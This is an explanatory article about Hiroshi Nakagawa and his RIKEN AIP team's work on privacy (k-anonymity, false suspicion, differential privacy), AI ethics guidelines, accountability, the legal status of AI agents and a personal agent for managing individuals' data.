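# Hiroshi Nakagawa and the RIKEN AIP team on AI ethics, personal data and law

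## Who Hiroshi Nakagawa is and what his RIKEN team did

Hiroshi Nakagawa is a Japanese information scientist who worked on web search and data privacy at the University of Tokyo. He later led the AI Utilization in Society and Legal System Team (the society and law team, for short), a small team that studied the ethics and law of artificial intelligence. It belonged to the Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (AIP), a state-funded AI research centre in Tokyo that is part of RIKEN, Japan's national research institute. Nakagawa and his colleagues compared AI ethics guidelines, studied software that would manage a person's data, and asked what should happen to that data when the person dies. He came to these subjects from engineering, through the practical problem of how an organisation can release data about people without harming them.

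### From name search to privacy

Nakagawa graduated in electrical engineering from the University of Tokyo in 1975 and received his doctorate there in 1980, according to the author's note in his 2016 textbook *プライバシー保護入門* (Introduction to Privacy Protection). He then taught at Yokohama National University, rising from lecturer to professor, and moved to the University of Tokyo's Information Technology Center as a professor in August 1999.

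One of his subjects there was telling apart people who share a name. A web search for a common name returns pages about several people, and a program has to sort them by person. In a 2009 contest on this task, his group came second with an accuracy score of 0.80 out of 1, behind a Hong Kong team at 0.81.

Telling namesakes apart turned out to matter for privacy. In the spring of 2013, Japanese courts decided two suits against Google over search suggestions that linked a plaintiff's name with words hinting at crime. One court ordered Google to stop showing the suggestions, and the other suit failed. In *k-Anonymization of Locations and False Light*, Nakagawa and Sumino (2013) used the suits as examples of a harm that privacy researchers had overlooked, in which a person comes under suspicion because of information that has nothing to do with them. They argued that programs that separated namesakes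 perfectly would prevent such mix-ups, but with a score of 0.80, no program was close to doing so.

A bigger dispute followed in July 2013, when the press reported that JR East, a railway company, planned to sell anonymised travel records from its Suica fare cards through Hitachi. Many people objected on social media, and the sale did not go ahead. The government had just made the use of personal data a policy goal, and its regulatory reform council wanted a standard of anonymisation that would let companies use and even resell such data without the consent of the people concerned. In December 2013 a government working group replied that no general method could achieve this.

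### k-anonymity and false suspicion

The working group mainly had k-anonymity in mind, a method that the American computer scientist Latanya Sweeney had proposed. Deleting names from a table does not make it anonymous, because birth date, sex and postcode together often single out one person, and anyone with a second list that pairs those details with names can put the name back. Nakagawa and Sumino note that this works close to 90 percent of the time with the public electoral rolls in the United States. To prevent this, the data holder blurs the identifying details until every record shares them with at least k − 1 others.

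Their main example has four records of where people were at a certain hour. Blurring ages and addresses makes the table 4-anonymous:

| Record | Details before | Details after | Whereabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Man, 35, Hongo, Bunkyo ward | Man, 30s, Bunkyo ward | Moneylender's shop |
| B | Man, 30, Yushima, Bunkyo ward | Man, 30s, Bunkyo ward | University |
| C | Man, 33, Yayoi, Bunkyo ward | Man, 30s, Bunkyo ward | University |
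| D | Man, 39, Sendagi, Bunkyo ward | Man, 30s, Bunkyo ward | Hospital |

Nobody can now tell which of the four visited the moneylender. But a reader who knows that B is in the table must now assume a one in four chance that he was the borrower, even though the original record placed him at the university. The same is true of C and D. This suspicion can harm a man who is looking for a job or a wife. The Japanese word for the effect is *nureginu*, a false accusation. The paper's English term is "false light", though "false suspicion" is closer to what it describes.

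Two well-known refinements of k-anonymity do not solve its problem. The first, l-diversity, requires each group to contain at least l different values of the sensitive item. A group of three might then include one patient with a serious infection and two with colds, and each patient with a cold would face a one in three suspicion of having the infection. The second, t-closeness, requires each group to resemble the whole population. Nakagawa and Sumino estimate that this would take groups of about a thousand for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

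Whether a chance of one in four hardens into suspicion depends on who is looking. The authors model an observer who meets someone back from a hospital and wonders about influenza. Let p be the share of the group that has the disease, q the chance of catching it, L the loss from falling ill and C the cost of taking precautions. The observer treats the other person as infected when

$$p > \frac{C}{qL}.$$

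Real people would follow a smoother curve, but the authors expect it to keep the same shape, with suspicion falling away steeply once p is small enough. If s people in a group of k did the thing in question, then p = s/k, and a larger k helps. It also puts more innocent people in the group. The paper's formula for the expected total harm to them is

$$B\,\frac{(k-s)^2}{k}\,P,$$

where B is the damage to one falsely suspected person and P the probability of suspicion. With one borrower in the group, the middle factor is 2.25 for k = 4 and about 28 for k = 30. The larger group therefore does less harm overall only if P falls more than twelvefold. (The formula seems to discount for innocence twice, since it already adds up over innocent people only. Without the second discount the factors are 3 and 29, and the point stands.)

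This argument is only a sketch. An employer cannot catch a debt from an applicant, so the reasoning about influenza applies only loosely to the moneylender, and the authors left measuring real suspicion to later work. They did suggest a remedy for location data, where k-anonymity means enlarging an area on the map until it holds k people. The data holder can divide a hospital into four parts and extend each part into the surrounding streets, so that each area includes only a quarter of the patients, instead of drawing one huge area around the whole hospital. Two years later, Sumino, Arai and Nakagawa (2015), in *Preventing A False Light Caused by k-anonymity with Dividing Databases*, tested algorithms that give special treatment to the records likely to cause suspicion. The algorithms made false suspicion less likely in tests on real data to which the researchers had added sensitive attributes.

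In *Technical Problem of Anonymity for Real Society Application*, Nakagawa (2014) argued that k-anonymity fails for most of the data businesses want. Suppose company A blurs its customers' ages and addresses but leaves each customer's purchases unchanged, and company B has records of the same purchases and the customers' train journeys. B can match the two tables using the purchases alone. To prevent this, A would have to blur everything, and the data would lose most of their value.

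He proposed asking whether an outsider could have observed the event behind a record. A stalker can watch someone go through a ticket gate, for example, but cannot watch their blood test. He argued that k-anonymity is effective only where outsiders could not have observed the event and the table still contains details such as age and address. By this reasoning, medical records are easier to anonymise than train journeys because they come from settings that were already private. He admitted that this looks backwards. He still wanted hospitals to keep such data to themselves, because nobody can undo a leak.

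He instead recommended giving people control over their own data, with a right to see how others use it and to have it deleted, built into systems from the design stage. He thought people would find this easier to trust than k-anonymity with a k of five or less. He also wrote that it would, in principle, let people who are falsely suspected clear their names. He does not discuss the problem that B can clear himself only by revealing where he was, and that if C and D do the same, A is exposed.

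### The law and the textbook

The law behind this debate is Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI), which covers living individuals. The Diet passed it in 2003, and it took full effect in 2005. It was revised in September 2015 to catch up with ten years of change in information technology, according to Shimpo (2016) in *The Point at Issue regarding the revised Japanese Personal Information Protection Act*. The act binds public bodies and every business that handles personal information. Businesses generally need a person's consent to pass their personal data to a third party. A Personal Information Protection Commission supervises compliance.

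The revision took effect in May 2017 and created a class of "anonymously processed information". Businesses may share such data without consent under certain conditions, as Kuromasa, Oguri and Matsui explain in *匿名加工・再識別コンテストにおける安全性指標の社会実装に向けた検討*, a paper on measuring the safety of anonymised data. Lawmakers thus allowed a kind of sharing that Nakagawa had doubted could be made safe in general. The control he had asked for remained limited. According to *監修のことば*, the foreword to a 2024 Japanese law book, people can demand disclosure only of certain data and on grounds set out in the act, and the act's statement of purpose does not give privacy a prominent place.

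Nakagawa's textbook came out in February 2016, after the revision had passed but before it took effect. The subtitle translates as "legal systems and mathematical foundations", and the 246-page book is for general readers who want a basis for joining the debate. The first chapter opens with the Suica affair.

### Differential privacy without sensitivity

k-anonymity is a property of a finished table. Differential privacy, the other idea Nakagawa worked on, is a property of the procedure that produces a result. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and a procedure ρ that involves some randomness. It satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set A of possible results,

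$$\rho_D(A) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\rho_{D'}(A) + \delta,$$

where ρ_D(A) is the probability that the result from D falls in A. With ε = 0.1, one person's record can make any result at most about 10.5 percent more likely, plus the small allowance δ.

A standard way to meet this condition is the exponential mechanism. A statistician who fits a model would normally publish the parameters θ with the smallest total loss, that is, the best fit to the data. Under the exponential mechanism the statistician draws θ at random instead, with a density proportional to

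$$\exp\Big(-\beta\sum_i \ell(\theta,x_i)\Big)\,\pi(\theta).$$

Here ℓ is the loss on one record and π is a prior distribution chosen beforehand. A large β keeps the draw near the best fit but weakens privacy. Under the classical rule, β can be at most ε/(2Δ), where the sensitivity Δ is the most that changing one record can change the total loss. For many models Δ is infinite. In logistic regression, a common method for sorting cases into two classes, the loss on a misclassified record grows without limit as the parameters grow, so no β above zero satisfies the classical rule.

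Minami, Arai and colleagues (2016), in *Differential Privacy without Sensitivity*, found a way round this. The colleagues were Issei Sato and Nakagawa, and all four were at the University of Tokyo, so the result is earlier university work and not a product of the RIKEN team. They put the limit on the slope of the loss instead of its size. Suppose the loss is convex and its slope never exceeds L, and the prior is concentrated to a degree m (for a bell curve, m is one over the variance). Then the random draw is (ε, δ)-differentially private as long as

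$$\beta \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2L}\sqrt{\frac{m}{1+2\log(1/\delta)}}.$$

In the proof, Minami and colleagues show that the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities, one from D and one from D′, has a small average and rarely rises far above it; δ covers the rare cases. With L = 1, ε = 1 and δ at one in 100,000, a prior with m = 100 allows β up to about 1.02. Ordinary Bayesian statistics corresponds to β = 1, so a single draw from the usual posterior distribution is already private. With m = 1 the limit drops to 0.10. A tight prior protects people by limiting how much the answer changes when one record changes, which also means the data count for less.

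The theorem requires a δ above zero. It also does not cover squared error over an unbounded range, because the slope of that loss is unbounded too. A second theorem covers strongly convex losses when the parameters stay within a ball, and its guarantee gets easier to meet as the dataset grows. In practice, exact draws from such distributions are rarely available, as Dziugaite and Roy (2018) also stress in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*. Still, the result addressed a real difficulty. Rubinstein and Aldà (2017), in *Pain-Free Random Differential Privacy with Sensitivity Sampling*, call calculating sensitivity the main challenge in many applications, and cite the 2016 paper for a special case that avoids this calculation.

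### The society and law team

RIKEN opened AIP in April 2016 as the base of a ten-year project of the education and science ministry. Its director, Masashi Sugiyama, described the plan in a magazine column, *理化学研究所革新知能統合研究センターの挑戦* (2017). Three ministries each had an AI centre, and AIP was responsible for the mathematical groundwork. AIP started with three groups, one for general methods, one for applications and one for AI in society. The last was to study how data circulate, what institutions and ethics would make AI acceptable, and how AI researchers should behave.

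Nakagawa was director of RIKEN AIP's Artificial Intelligence in Society Research Group in January 2019, according to a notice on the group's page. By 2025 Koiti Hasida, who works on decentralised personal data, headed the group, and Nakagawa directed one of its six units. The other five worked on decentralised data, the public image of AI in East Asia, economic statistics, security and privacy, and AI safety.

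The team's stated subject was the ethics that should guide how AI works and where people use it. RIKEN AIP's July 2025 brochure lists its main topics as privacy protection, explainability, accountability, trustworthiness and AI agents, along with the APPI and foreign laws that affect Japan, especially the European Union's data protection regulation. From fiscal 2021 the team also studied personal data after death and the place of AI in postmodern thought such as actor-network theory, which treats both people and things as participants in a network. Nakagawa also published a book on AI in 2019, took part in government work on AI guidelines, and led the Japanese side of PATH-AI, a project with British partners on privacy, agency and trust.

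In November 2025, RIKEN AIP's page on the team listed a director and thirteen other members, all visiting scientists. They included lawyers, the privacy engineer Hiroaki Kikuchi and Arisa Ema, a scholar of science and technology. Yoichiro Itakura, the senior visiting scientist, joined AIP in April 2017. According to his biography in *プライバシーに関する契約についての考察* (2019), a set of slides on privacy contracts, he was also a partner in a Tokyo law firm and a visiting professor at another institute, and had earlier spent almost three years in the government office for personal information protection. A team like this can bring together law and computer science at little cost, but it is less suited to building and testing systems, which takes full-time staff.

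### The 2026 reorganisation

The ministry's ten-year project ended with fiscal 2025, and AIP continued without it. In the July 2025 brochure, Sugiyama still promised work on "fairness, safety, legal systems, and governance", and AIP's website still listed the society group and Nakagawa's team in January 2026. RIKEN AIP's April 2026 brochure lists three new groups, for mathematical, domain and physical intelligence. It does not list the society group, the society and law team, Hasida's data team, or Osamu Sakura's team on science, technology and society. In his new message, Sugiyama mentions reliability, interpretability and safety, but not law.

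The more technical units of the old group remain. Jun Sakuma leads a team on security and privacy, and Takahiro Hoshino leads one on economic data. Hiromi Arai, who has written with Nakagawa on false suspicion and differential privacy, leads the AI Safety and Reliability Unit. The unit's 2025 entry described joint work with the social sciences and humanities, while its 2026 entry lists machine learning, computer security and human–computer interaction.

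## Comparing AI ethics guidelines and defining accountability

From 2017, governments, research groups and professional bodies published many non-binding guidelines on how to develop and use AI ethically. In *Focuses of Recent AI Ethics Guidelines and Personal AI Agent*, Nakagawa (2020) compared nine influential ones, including the Government of Japan's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* (2019), which he had helped to write. He used the comparison again in *PATH－AI*, the 2023 final report of the PATH－AI project, and added a part on European and American policy.

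| Guideline | Issuer | Year | Intended readers, according to Nakagawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles | Future of Life Institute | 2017 | Developers, policymakers |
| Ethical Guidelines | Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) | 2017 | Developers, AI itself |
| Draft AI R&D Guidelines | Japan's communications ministry | 2017 | Developers |
| Ethically Aligned Design, version 2 | IEEE, an engineers' association | 2017 | Mainly developers |
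| Ethically Aligned Design, first edition | IEEE | 2019 | Mainly developers |
| Social Principles of Human-Centric AI | Japan's Cabinet Office | 2019 | Developers, users, policymakers |
| Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI | European Commission's expert group | 2019 | Developers, policymakers |
| Recommendation on AI | OECD | 2019 | Policymakers |
| AI Utilization Guidelines | Japan's communications ministry | 2019 | Developers, policymakers, consumers |

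(The IEEE's version 2 was a draft, and the first edition is the finished text.) Nakagawa listed sixteen themes and marked which guidelines stress each of them. These are the main results:

| Theme | Guidelines that stress it | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy, well-being | 9 | All |
| Human rights | 8 | All but the AI Utilization Guidelines |
| Fairness, safety | 8 | All but Asilomar |
| Transparency, accountability | 7 | All but Asilomar and JSAI |
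| Trust | 5 | All five from 2019 |
| Control of AI | 3, and JSAI in part | The four from 2017 |
| Military use | 3 | Asilomar, IEEE version 2, EU |

In the rows for trust and control, the guidelines divide by year. All four from 2017 deal with control of AI, meaning how humans can keep command of a machine that equals or surpasses their intelligence. None of the five from 2019 does. Trust shows the opposite pattern. Nakagawa concluded that the debate had moved from a distant threat to the problems of AI already in use.

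A change of authors might also explain this. The Future of Life Institute works on catastrophic risks, while governments and international bodies issued most of the 2019 texts. But the IEEE and the communications ministry issued documents in both years, and both dropped control and added trust. That supports Nakagawa's reading, although the ministry's first document was about developing AI and its second was about using it.

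The marks are rough. The EU guidelines get full credit for covering misuse, although they mention it only once and propose nothing against it. The IEEE's first edition gets no mark for control, yet Nakagawa observes that its passages on safety discuss how superhuman AI could be made safe for humanity. One text may mention human rights in passing and another 140 times. In *AI 原則の国際的な潮流と日本のAI 原則の特質*, Hatakeyama and Oiso compared the communications ministry's principles with international ones and found differences between items that look identical, for example on emergencies and sustainability.

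Nakagawa was also judging some of his own work. He had a part in the two Japanese texts of 2019 and sat on the IEEE committee for the chapters on personal data. He rates the IEEE texts far above the others on misuse and gives reasons that a reader can check, such as the IEEE's proposals to protect whistleblowers and to use insurance to compensate victims. He also calls the IEEE's proposal for software agents that manage a person's data very advanced.

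### The view that superhuman AI was remote

Nakagawa traces the early guidelines to two books, Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which spread the idea that AI might overtake and threaten people. Four of the 23 Asilomar principles that he cites show this influence. One requires strict controls on any AI that can rapidly improve or copy itself. JSAI's guidelines end with a related requirement that an AI must follow the same rules as JSAI's human members to become a member of society.

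In Nakagawa's account, further research then showed that human-level AI was still a long way off, and people began to strongly doubt that superintelligence was possible. He cites little evidence for this. A footnote gives 2045 as Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, but Kurzweil gave 2029 for that and 2045 for the singularity. Nakagawa also credits Bostrom with the argument that an irreversible catastrophe deserves early attention even if it is unlikely, and showing that human-level AI is a long way off does not refute that argument.

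The passage was out of date soon after the final report repeated it. In May 2023 the funder's evaluators regretted that the project offered no outlook on where AI was heading, although ChatGPT had come into wide use before the project ended. They also criticised a tendency to treat "AI" as a single thing. By November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had written in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. The group's forecasters put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory.

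These are forecasts, and other researchers see the situation differently. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026) expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI has effects, though they also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Nakagawa was right that guidelines had to deal with the AI people were already using, but wrong to treat that as a reason to set the older question aside.

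In its 2020 white paper, the European Commission called for people to monitor AI systems and stop them when necessary. Nakagawa objected that a person cannot intervene in a system that acts within microseconds, a point that applies to both kinds of AI. He thought only another AI working at the same speed could intervene, which leaves open how people would check the supervising AI.

### From explanation to trust

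Accountability had a place in seven of the nine guidelines, but the word covers several duties. Nakagawa sorted them into a chain:

1. **Explanation:** the system can produce an account of what it did, and people can understand it.
2. **Responsible party:** someone has settled in advance who must answer for an accident.
3. **Transparency:** this combines the first two steps with records for tracing the cause and communication between those involved.
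4. **Accountability:** this adds compensation, other remedies, a duty to report harm and measures to limit further harm.
5. **Trust:** users who cannot judge all this decide to rely on the system anyway.

Suppose a care home uses an AI system that watches the beds at night and calls staff when a resident gets up. One night it does not call, and a resident falls and breaks her hip. Her family cannot interpret the thousands of internal values in the system's logs, so the supplier builds a decision tree, a simple chart of yes-or-no questions that imitates the system's behaviour. The chart suggests that the system mistakes slow movements under a heavy blanket for turning over. Nakagawa describes such imitation as the more promising line of research, because attempts to explain a system from its inner workings had made little progress. Although the chart matches the system's answers, the system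 may produce them for different reasons.

The next step is to find out who is responsible for the fall. The staff used the system correctly. The supplier had retrained it a month earlier, and the sensor came from another firm. If the contracts make the supplier responsible for such failures and the records confirm the cause, the family has transparency but still has a hospital bill. Accountability requires the supplier or its insurer to pay, the home to report the fall, and the supplier to correct the system in every other home that uses it.

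Nakagawa expects the second step to be especially hard. Blame is easy to assign when an operator makes an obvious mistake. But a system that keeps learning can fail even when the operator does everything right, and then the fault may lie with its designer or with whoever made the tools. Insurers face the same uncertainty when they write a policy.

This is why he objects to the usual Japanese translation of accountability, *setsumei sekinin* (literally "duty to explain"). People use it as if an explanation were enough. In the example, the supplier could publish its decision tree and consider its duty met. Nakagawa suspects the term is a mistranslation, and points out that the communications ministry's guidelines use the English loanword instead. The Social Principles include both terms.

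The last step concerns people who were not involved, such as another family choosing a care home. The IEEE's first edition lists conditions for these people to trust the system, including reproducible results and freedom from bias. Nakagawa thinks ordinary users care more about the operator, and want to know whether its systems have caused accidents, whether it has kept its promises, and whether it paid when something went wrong.

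That is plausible, but a harmful system can still have a good record. If a system seriously harms one user in 10,000 each year, a service with 1,000 users has about a 74 percent chance of going three years without seriously harming anyone. New operators have no record. Outsiders hear about accidents only if operators report them, so users who judge by the record still depend on the reporting duty in the fourth step.

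The legal philosopher Takehiro Ohya, who wrote another part of *PATH－AI*, connects accountability and trust differently, starting from how people rely on each other. A client who knows enough to check an assistant's work needs transparency. A patient cannot check a doctor, so the state tests and licenses doctors. Someone who manages an inheritance has to make choices that nobody could specify in advance, so the law makes that person justify them afterwards and repay losses if the justification fails. Ohya therefore thinks accountability makes this last kind of trust reasonable, whereas Nakagawa thinks people resort to trust because accountability is too complicated for them. Ohya also argues that rules should aim at the trustworthiness of the system, which others can assess, rather than at users' feelings. An operator's record would then be one piece of evidence of trustworthiness among several.

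### Fairness and the 2019 book

Nakagawa published *Uragawa kara miru AI* (AI seen from behind: threats, history, ethics) in September 2019. Three months later he gave a talk to a communications ministry study group. His slides, *AI倫理とエージェント* (2019), include a section titled "the threat of AI that looks weak", which reflects his interest in the dangers of ordinary systems.

The book's fifth chapter deals with fairness. Nakagawa argues that measures such as affirmative action can easily produce discrimination in the other direction. The hard part is deciding which attributes matter, such as sex or age. Once someone has decided, engineers know how to make a system treat groups equally and how to handle details that stand in for those attributes.

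Suppose a bank's system approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women for a loan. The bank then requires equal approval rates and keeps the total at 100 loans, so 50 men and 50 women get them. Ten men lose their loans to ten women with lower scores. The men have a fair complaint if the scores were accurate, but a much weaker one if the scores came from data that undervalued women.

Most of the nine guidelines call for fairness without defining it. The IEEE's first edition explicitly declines to choose a single definition, and Nakagawa thinks this may be because the IEEE saw how difficult it is to choose one. He faults the EU guidelines for discussing biased results without mentioning the data and algorithms that cause them, both of which the Social Principles mention.

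The book also covers the ethics of military AI. In his later comparison, Nakagawa assumes that military use is undesirable but doubts that ethics guidelines can do much about it. He argues that talks on weapons depend on national interests, and that states that gave up AI weapons would still need a way to respond to terrorists who used them.

### Who answers for an AI agent

From about 2021, Nakagawa looked for another way to settle who pays for an accident. In *AI エージェントの法的位置づけ* (The Legal Status of AI Agents), slides for a Cabinet Office council on the AI principles, he proposed that an AI agent acting for someone could have some form of corporate personality, a limited legal status like a company's. He proposed setting aside the question of whether an AI could be a person in the human sense.

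The argument draws on a 1992 thought experiment by the American legal scholar Lawrence Solum. A program first helps a human trustee manage simple trusts. Later it invests better than the trustee, who has to follow its advice. Eventually the trustee has nothing left to do, and Solum concludes that the law should let the program take over. Critics object that a program cannot pay damages, and Solum answers that insurance could cover them. However, insurers do not cover deliberate wrongdoing. According to the slides, designers can build an AI to avoid such wrongdoing, but nobody can guarantee that yet.

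In *The historical background of the legal positioning of AI agents*, a May 2025 paper for JSAI's annual conference, Nakagawa (2025) asked which of a human agent's actions an AI could perform. To answer this, he worked through the Third Restatement of Agency, an American summary of the law on people who act for others. He distinguished a tool that strictly follows instructions from an autonomous AI that makes its own choices within the client's directions. He meant the results to help people write guidelines on which tasks to delegate.

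A poster for RIKEN AIP's symposium in March 2026 develops the distinction. Nakagawa (2026) describes three arrangements:

- The user controls a simple tool in detail and is liable for what it does.
- The user buys insurance for a more independent agent, and chooses the premium and the excess.
- The agent owns assets and pays for losses itself.

The second arrangement invites disputes over whether the user gave poor instructions or the software misunderstood good ones. The third could compensate the user faster, but, as Nakagawa acknowledged in his 2021 slides, a claim might no longer reach the agent's owner or operator. A firm could then run a risky agent that holds few assets, leaving its victims with little compensation. The poster also cites an opponent, Marshall (2023), who wants to keep AI on the sidelines until safeguards exist to make it obey the law. Nakagawa returned to the subject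 in a chapter of *AIの倫理* (The Ethics of AI), a paperback published in December 2025.

He has also suggested a very different approach for self-driving cars. If they make accidents as rare as plane crashes, he argues, society should prioritize finding the cause over holding anyone legally responsible. This may well prevent more accidents, but it drops the second step of his own chain, and victims would need another source of compensation.

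### Committee work and its results

Nakagawa says that he, Ohya and Arisa Ema took part in writing the Social Principles. He says that he, Ohya and the legal scholar Satoshi Narihara also contributed to the content of the AI Utilization Guidelines as members of the communications ministry's Conference toward AI Network Society, which drew up the guidelines. He does not link any of them to a particular passage. The funder's evaluation adds only that the project passed its results to the conference. Committee membership can be weak evidence of contribution. Nakagawa sat on the IEEE's committee, for example, but gives most of the credit for its data chapters to the co-chair, John Havens.

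The ministry's guidelines use his preferred word for accountability, but either could have adopted it from the other. His influence is easier to test on legal personality, because he put a specific proposal to a government council. A health ministry notice to hospitals lists the state, local governments, research bodies, businesses and citizens as having duties under Japan's 2025 AI law, but not AI agents.

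The conference reviewed both of the ministry's guidelines in a July 2022 report. In April 2024 the communications and economy ministries merged them with a third set into the AI Guidelines for Business. *AIガバナンス関連施策の最新動向* (Nagano, 2025), a set of slides by an economy ministry official, describes the merged guidelines as supporting voluntary action, with separate advice for developers, providers and users. The ministries revise them once or twice a year.

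The Diet passed the AI law in May 2025, and the government issued a guideline under it in December. The guideline's ten headings appear in the communications ministry's *日本におけるAIガバナンス*, part of a 2026 white paper. They are almost the same as the seven Social Principles of 2019, but the government split "fairness, accountability, and transparency" into three and added safety. Accountability appears only as the loanword, without *setsumei sekinin*. Japan's AI Safety Institute still put the Social Principles first among the country's AI principles in *AI セーフティ ファクトシート 2025* (2026).

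### The charge of ethics-washing

Critics use "ethics-washing" to mean adopting ethical principles to put off regulation. In *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023), James Wright applied the term to Japanese policy between 2014 and 2023. He analysed official documents and interviewed three experts who had sat on the committees behind several sets of principles. He argues that progressive language conceals a deeply conservative approach that reproduces inequality and discrimination. In his view, the usual method of studying the ethical, legal and social implications of a technology suits a government that already regards the technology as inevitable and good.

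Wright, who made the criticism, had ties to Nakagawa's own project. He had run the British side of a PATH-AI survey, and he and David Leslie, who led the British team, presented an earlier version of the paper as *Exploring the development of Japan's AI governance and ethics landscape*.

The Social Principles support part of the criticism. Their introduction calls AI "a key technology to rescue society" from problems such as an ageing population and rural decline, and their final principle promotes innovation. But they also warn against using AI to control people's behaviour and against leaving some people behind. Three interviews are weak evidence of what the government intended. Showing that the principles reproduce discrimination would require evidence of their effects.

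Nakagawa's final report, which came out before Wright's article, contains a partial answer. Members of the government committees had agreed to avoid binding law because AI was changing fast and strict rules might hold it back. Nakagawa regarded the EU's alternative as heavy-handed and partly protectionist. But he wrote that developers want to build advanced or profitable products and may ignore guidelines that get in their way. He argued that guidelines only have an effect if they become part of state policy, which has more force. International standards could also help, since buyers can demand that a product meet them.

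The 2025 law only partly meets that condition. It gives the principles a legal basis, but the guideline issued under it is still voluntary. Under the guideline, a company could explain an accident but refuse to pay, which would fall short of accountability in Nakagawa's sense.

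## A personal AI agent to manage a person's data

Companies can ignore voluntary guidelines, so Nakagawa also wanted software that would act in the person's interest. He studied it in the PATH-AI project, which ran from January 2020 to March 2023. RIKEN AIP worked on the project with the University of Edinburgh and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. UK Research and Innovation and the Japan Science and Technology Agency funded it, according to a notice by RIKEN AIP (2023).

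The project had four themes. On the Japanese side, Osamu Sakura's group studied culture, Nakagawa designed the personal AI agent, Takehiro Ohya analysed trust and Satoshi Narihara worked on governance. In his final report, Nakagawa describes the common aim as AI that people feel so at home with that it seems part of themselves.

### How the agent decides

The idea builds on the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* of 2019. People normally hand over their data on a company's terms and find out later, if ever, what happened to the data. The IEEE proposed an agent that first compares the person's conditions with the company's stated plans for the data, and releases the data only if the two match. Nakagawa expected the agent to use AI for the reasoning, including comparing similar services and making compromises.

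Suppose a woman with high blood pressure wants to use an app that reads her measurements and tells her when to see a doctor. Her agent compares her conditions with the company's terms:

| Question | Her condition | The company's terms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advice on her blood pressure | The same | Match |
| Insurers | No access | No access | Match |
| Storage | One year, or two if necessary | Five years | Bargain |
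| University research | None yet | Shares data without names | Ask her |

The agent looks at other services and finds one that deletes data after a year but charges a monthly fee, which she has told it to avoid. It asks the first company to delete her data after two years, and the company agrees. It then asks her about the research, and she allows it. The agent sends her measurements only after she has agreed, and it saves her answer for the next request.

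This protection has limits. The agent can check what a company promises, but not whether the company keeps its word. A company that offers everyone the same terms has little reason to bargain. The law can also change after a company has the data. After the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, participants at one of the project's 2022 workshops discussed the risk to pregnant women in the United States who use medical chatbots.

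### Learning a person's conditions

In Nakagawa's design, the agent keeps one database of the person's data and another of the conditions for using them. Nobody can list every condition in advance, so the second database starts small. Whenever a request fits no existing condition, the agent asks the person and records the answer. Nakagawa thinks that after long use, the conditions would represent the person's wishes well enough for the agent to act on its own.

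A new agent would have to ask its user about almost everything, and its early mistakes could be serious. Nakagawa therefore wants the developer to supply ready-made conditions for sharing data, collected from other users with their consent. In his example of someone buying a car, the agent looks for people who have made similar purchases, downloads the conditions on which they gave data to a car seller, and goes through them with the buyer. Online shops use the same technique, called collaborative filtering, to recommend products.

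This creates a new privacy problem. The developer would replace users' names with numbers, but a long list of one person's purchases can still identify them, as Nakagawa warned about customer records in 2014. Removing the numbers as well would protect people better, but then the agent could no longer find similar users. He thinks the choice depends on whether the developer is run well enough to be trusted. The method also copies other people's habits, so if most car buyers give away more data than they need to, the agent will suggest doing the same.

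The agent could run on a phone or a personal cloud server, or it could be part of a social media platform or an "information bank", a business that manages people's data for them. A platform's own agent would have a conflict of interest because it would have to refuse requests from the company that built it. The project's aims included developing and testing algorithms, but the design chapter reports no tests, and Nakagawa left the implementation to later work. Nakagawa says Koiti Hasida's separate project has put similar ideas into practice and that local governments are adopting them.

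AI agents in use in 2026 can do much of what the design left open, such as reading long documents, comparing services, filling in forms and writing to companies. General-purpose agents usually receive personal data to finish a task, whereas Nakagawa's agent decides whether the data should be released at all. A user could ask a general-purpose agent to make that decision too, but it would usually run on an AI company's servers, so the company would see both the data and the user's conditions for releasing it.

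### Who pays for the agent's mistakes

If the agent in the example misread the terms, the woman's measurements could end up with an insurer. To consider how the law should handle such a mistake, Nakagawa starts from the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo's classification of agents. If the agent is a tool that she fully controls, existing law applies. If it has human-level intelligence, the law would have to treat it like a person. Most personal agents would fall between these extremes, acting on their own within limits.

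Nakagawa assumes that these agents have the limited legal status he had proposed to the Cabinet Office council, with assets of their own. A contract between the agent and its operator would then determine which of them pays. The manufacturer's share is harder to decide, partly because the user may have altered the agent or failed to update it. Nakagawa suggests that operators, manufacturers and the authorities negotiate a threshold for exemption from liability, chosen to minimise the combined losses of victims and industry. This would keep total losses low but could still leave one patient with a heavy loss.

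Narihara looked at a different model, the English law of vicarious liability, which can make an employer liable for harm done by an employee. He studied how it might apply to food delivery platforms and their riders, and thought it could also guide the law on people and companies that use AI agents. Under such a rule, the woman would have a claim against a person or company, not only against software with few assets.

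An agent might also accept a contract that its user has never seen. Under the American Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody has reviewed it. Nakagawa suggests that a contract should take effect only once the person confirms it. Without that rule, the parties would have to agree in advance on who is excused if the contract fails. Confirmation is safer, but a user who has to study every contract gains little from having an agent.

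### Who can trust the agent

The person and the agent have to trust each other, and so do the agent and the companies it deals with. Existing login standards can confirm each party's identity, but Nakagawa points out that this is not enough, because malware can take over the agent or a criminal can pose as its owner. A hijacked agent could recommend a dishonest seller, agree to an absurd price or alter messages, and its owner would have no electronic way to notice.

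Nakagawa proposes that the developer, or a specialist company, monitor the agents from its own servers, because an attacker who took over an agent could also take over security software on the same phone. The company could, for example, look for contact with unusual websites, which is how security firms detect hijacked computers. He accepts that this would be expensive. The user would then have to trust mainly the company that monitors her agent, which Nakagawa thinks is easier for most people because a company has a reputation to lose.

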